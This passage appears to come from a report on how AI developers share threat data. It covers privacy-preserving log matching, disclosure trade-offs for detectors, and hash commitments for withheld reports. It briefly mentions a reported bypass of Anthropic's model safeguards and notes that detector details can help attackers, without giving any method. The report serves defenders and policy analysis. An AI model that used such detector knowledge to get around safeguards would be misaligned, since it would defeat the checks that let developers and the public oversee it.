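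The server was thus busy less than 5 percent of the time, which suggests that the amount of computation is no obstacle, at least for a group of this size. Six developers would need very little computation, because there are only 20 ways to choose three of them, compared with 5,456 for 33 institutions. Hourly matching may still be too slow, since more than 40 percent of attacks on institutions spread to another within an hour, according to a figure that Arpaci and colleagues cite.

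This was a test, not a deployment. CANARIE's live programme used the same three-institution rule, but its members still sent their logs in readable form. The faster version of the method depends on the central computer not colluding with any member. If one member gave it the shared key, it could try every IPv4 address, as it could with plain hashes. A second version splits the key among several parties to prevent this, but preparing the data takes about ten times as long.

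Private matching is already in everyday use to check for stolen passwords, a related kind of threat data. In 2019 Google released a browser extension that checks a user's password against about 4 billion leaked credentials without revealing the password to Google. More than 650,000 people used it in the first month, and it flagged about 1.5 percent of the sign-ins it checked. The extension is evidence that the mathematics works at scale, but it involves only one company and its users, and published examples of rival companies matching threat data this way in daily operation are hard to find.

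### How much to withhold

Those who favour secrecy argue that thieves also read public reports, so a defender who explains a detector may have to replace it. Critics answer that a warning without details is useless to other defenders, and that secrecy can also hide negligence. When a developer says only that it has "no indication" of a theft, an outsider can't tell whether it searched its storage logs.

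The June order against Anthropic shows the confusion that can follow when people have to act on evidence they can't discuss. The order reportedly followed a US company's warning to officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the method too narrow to justify the order. Hersman blames the confusion partly on a lack of shared facts, which left the government and Anthropic making up rules as they went. Publishing the method would have let outsiders judge the dispute, but it would also have given it to attackers.

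The decision to keep a detail secret should depend more on how quickly its owner can change it than on how sensitive it sounds. A developer can replace a threshold or a decoy within an hour and then tell other defenders about the old one. It may need months to redesign its key service, and an intelligence agency may never replace a lost source. Most details about detection therefore need to stay secret only for a limited time, and the developer should set a date to review each one it withholds.

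An inspector can check some of what remains secret on outsiders' behalf by examining the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a conclusion, much as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. The inspector must be free to publish an unfavourable result and to say which records the company refused to show.

A company can also commit to the contents of its full report without revealing them. On the day it finishes the report, it adds a long random number to the file and publishes the file's hash. If a regulator or court later obtains the file, a matching hash proves that nobody has changed it since. The random number prevents readers from guessing the contents of a short report and testing their guesses against the hash. A false report would still produce a valid hash, so somebody must also compare the report with the original logs.
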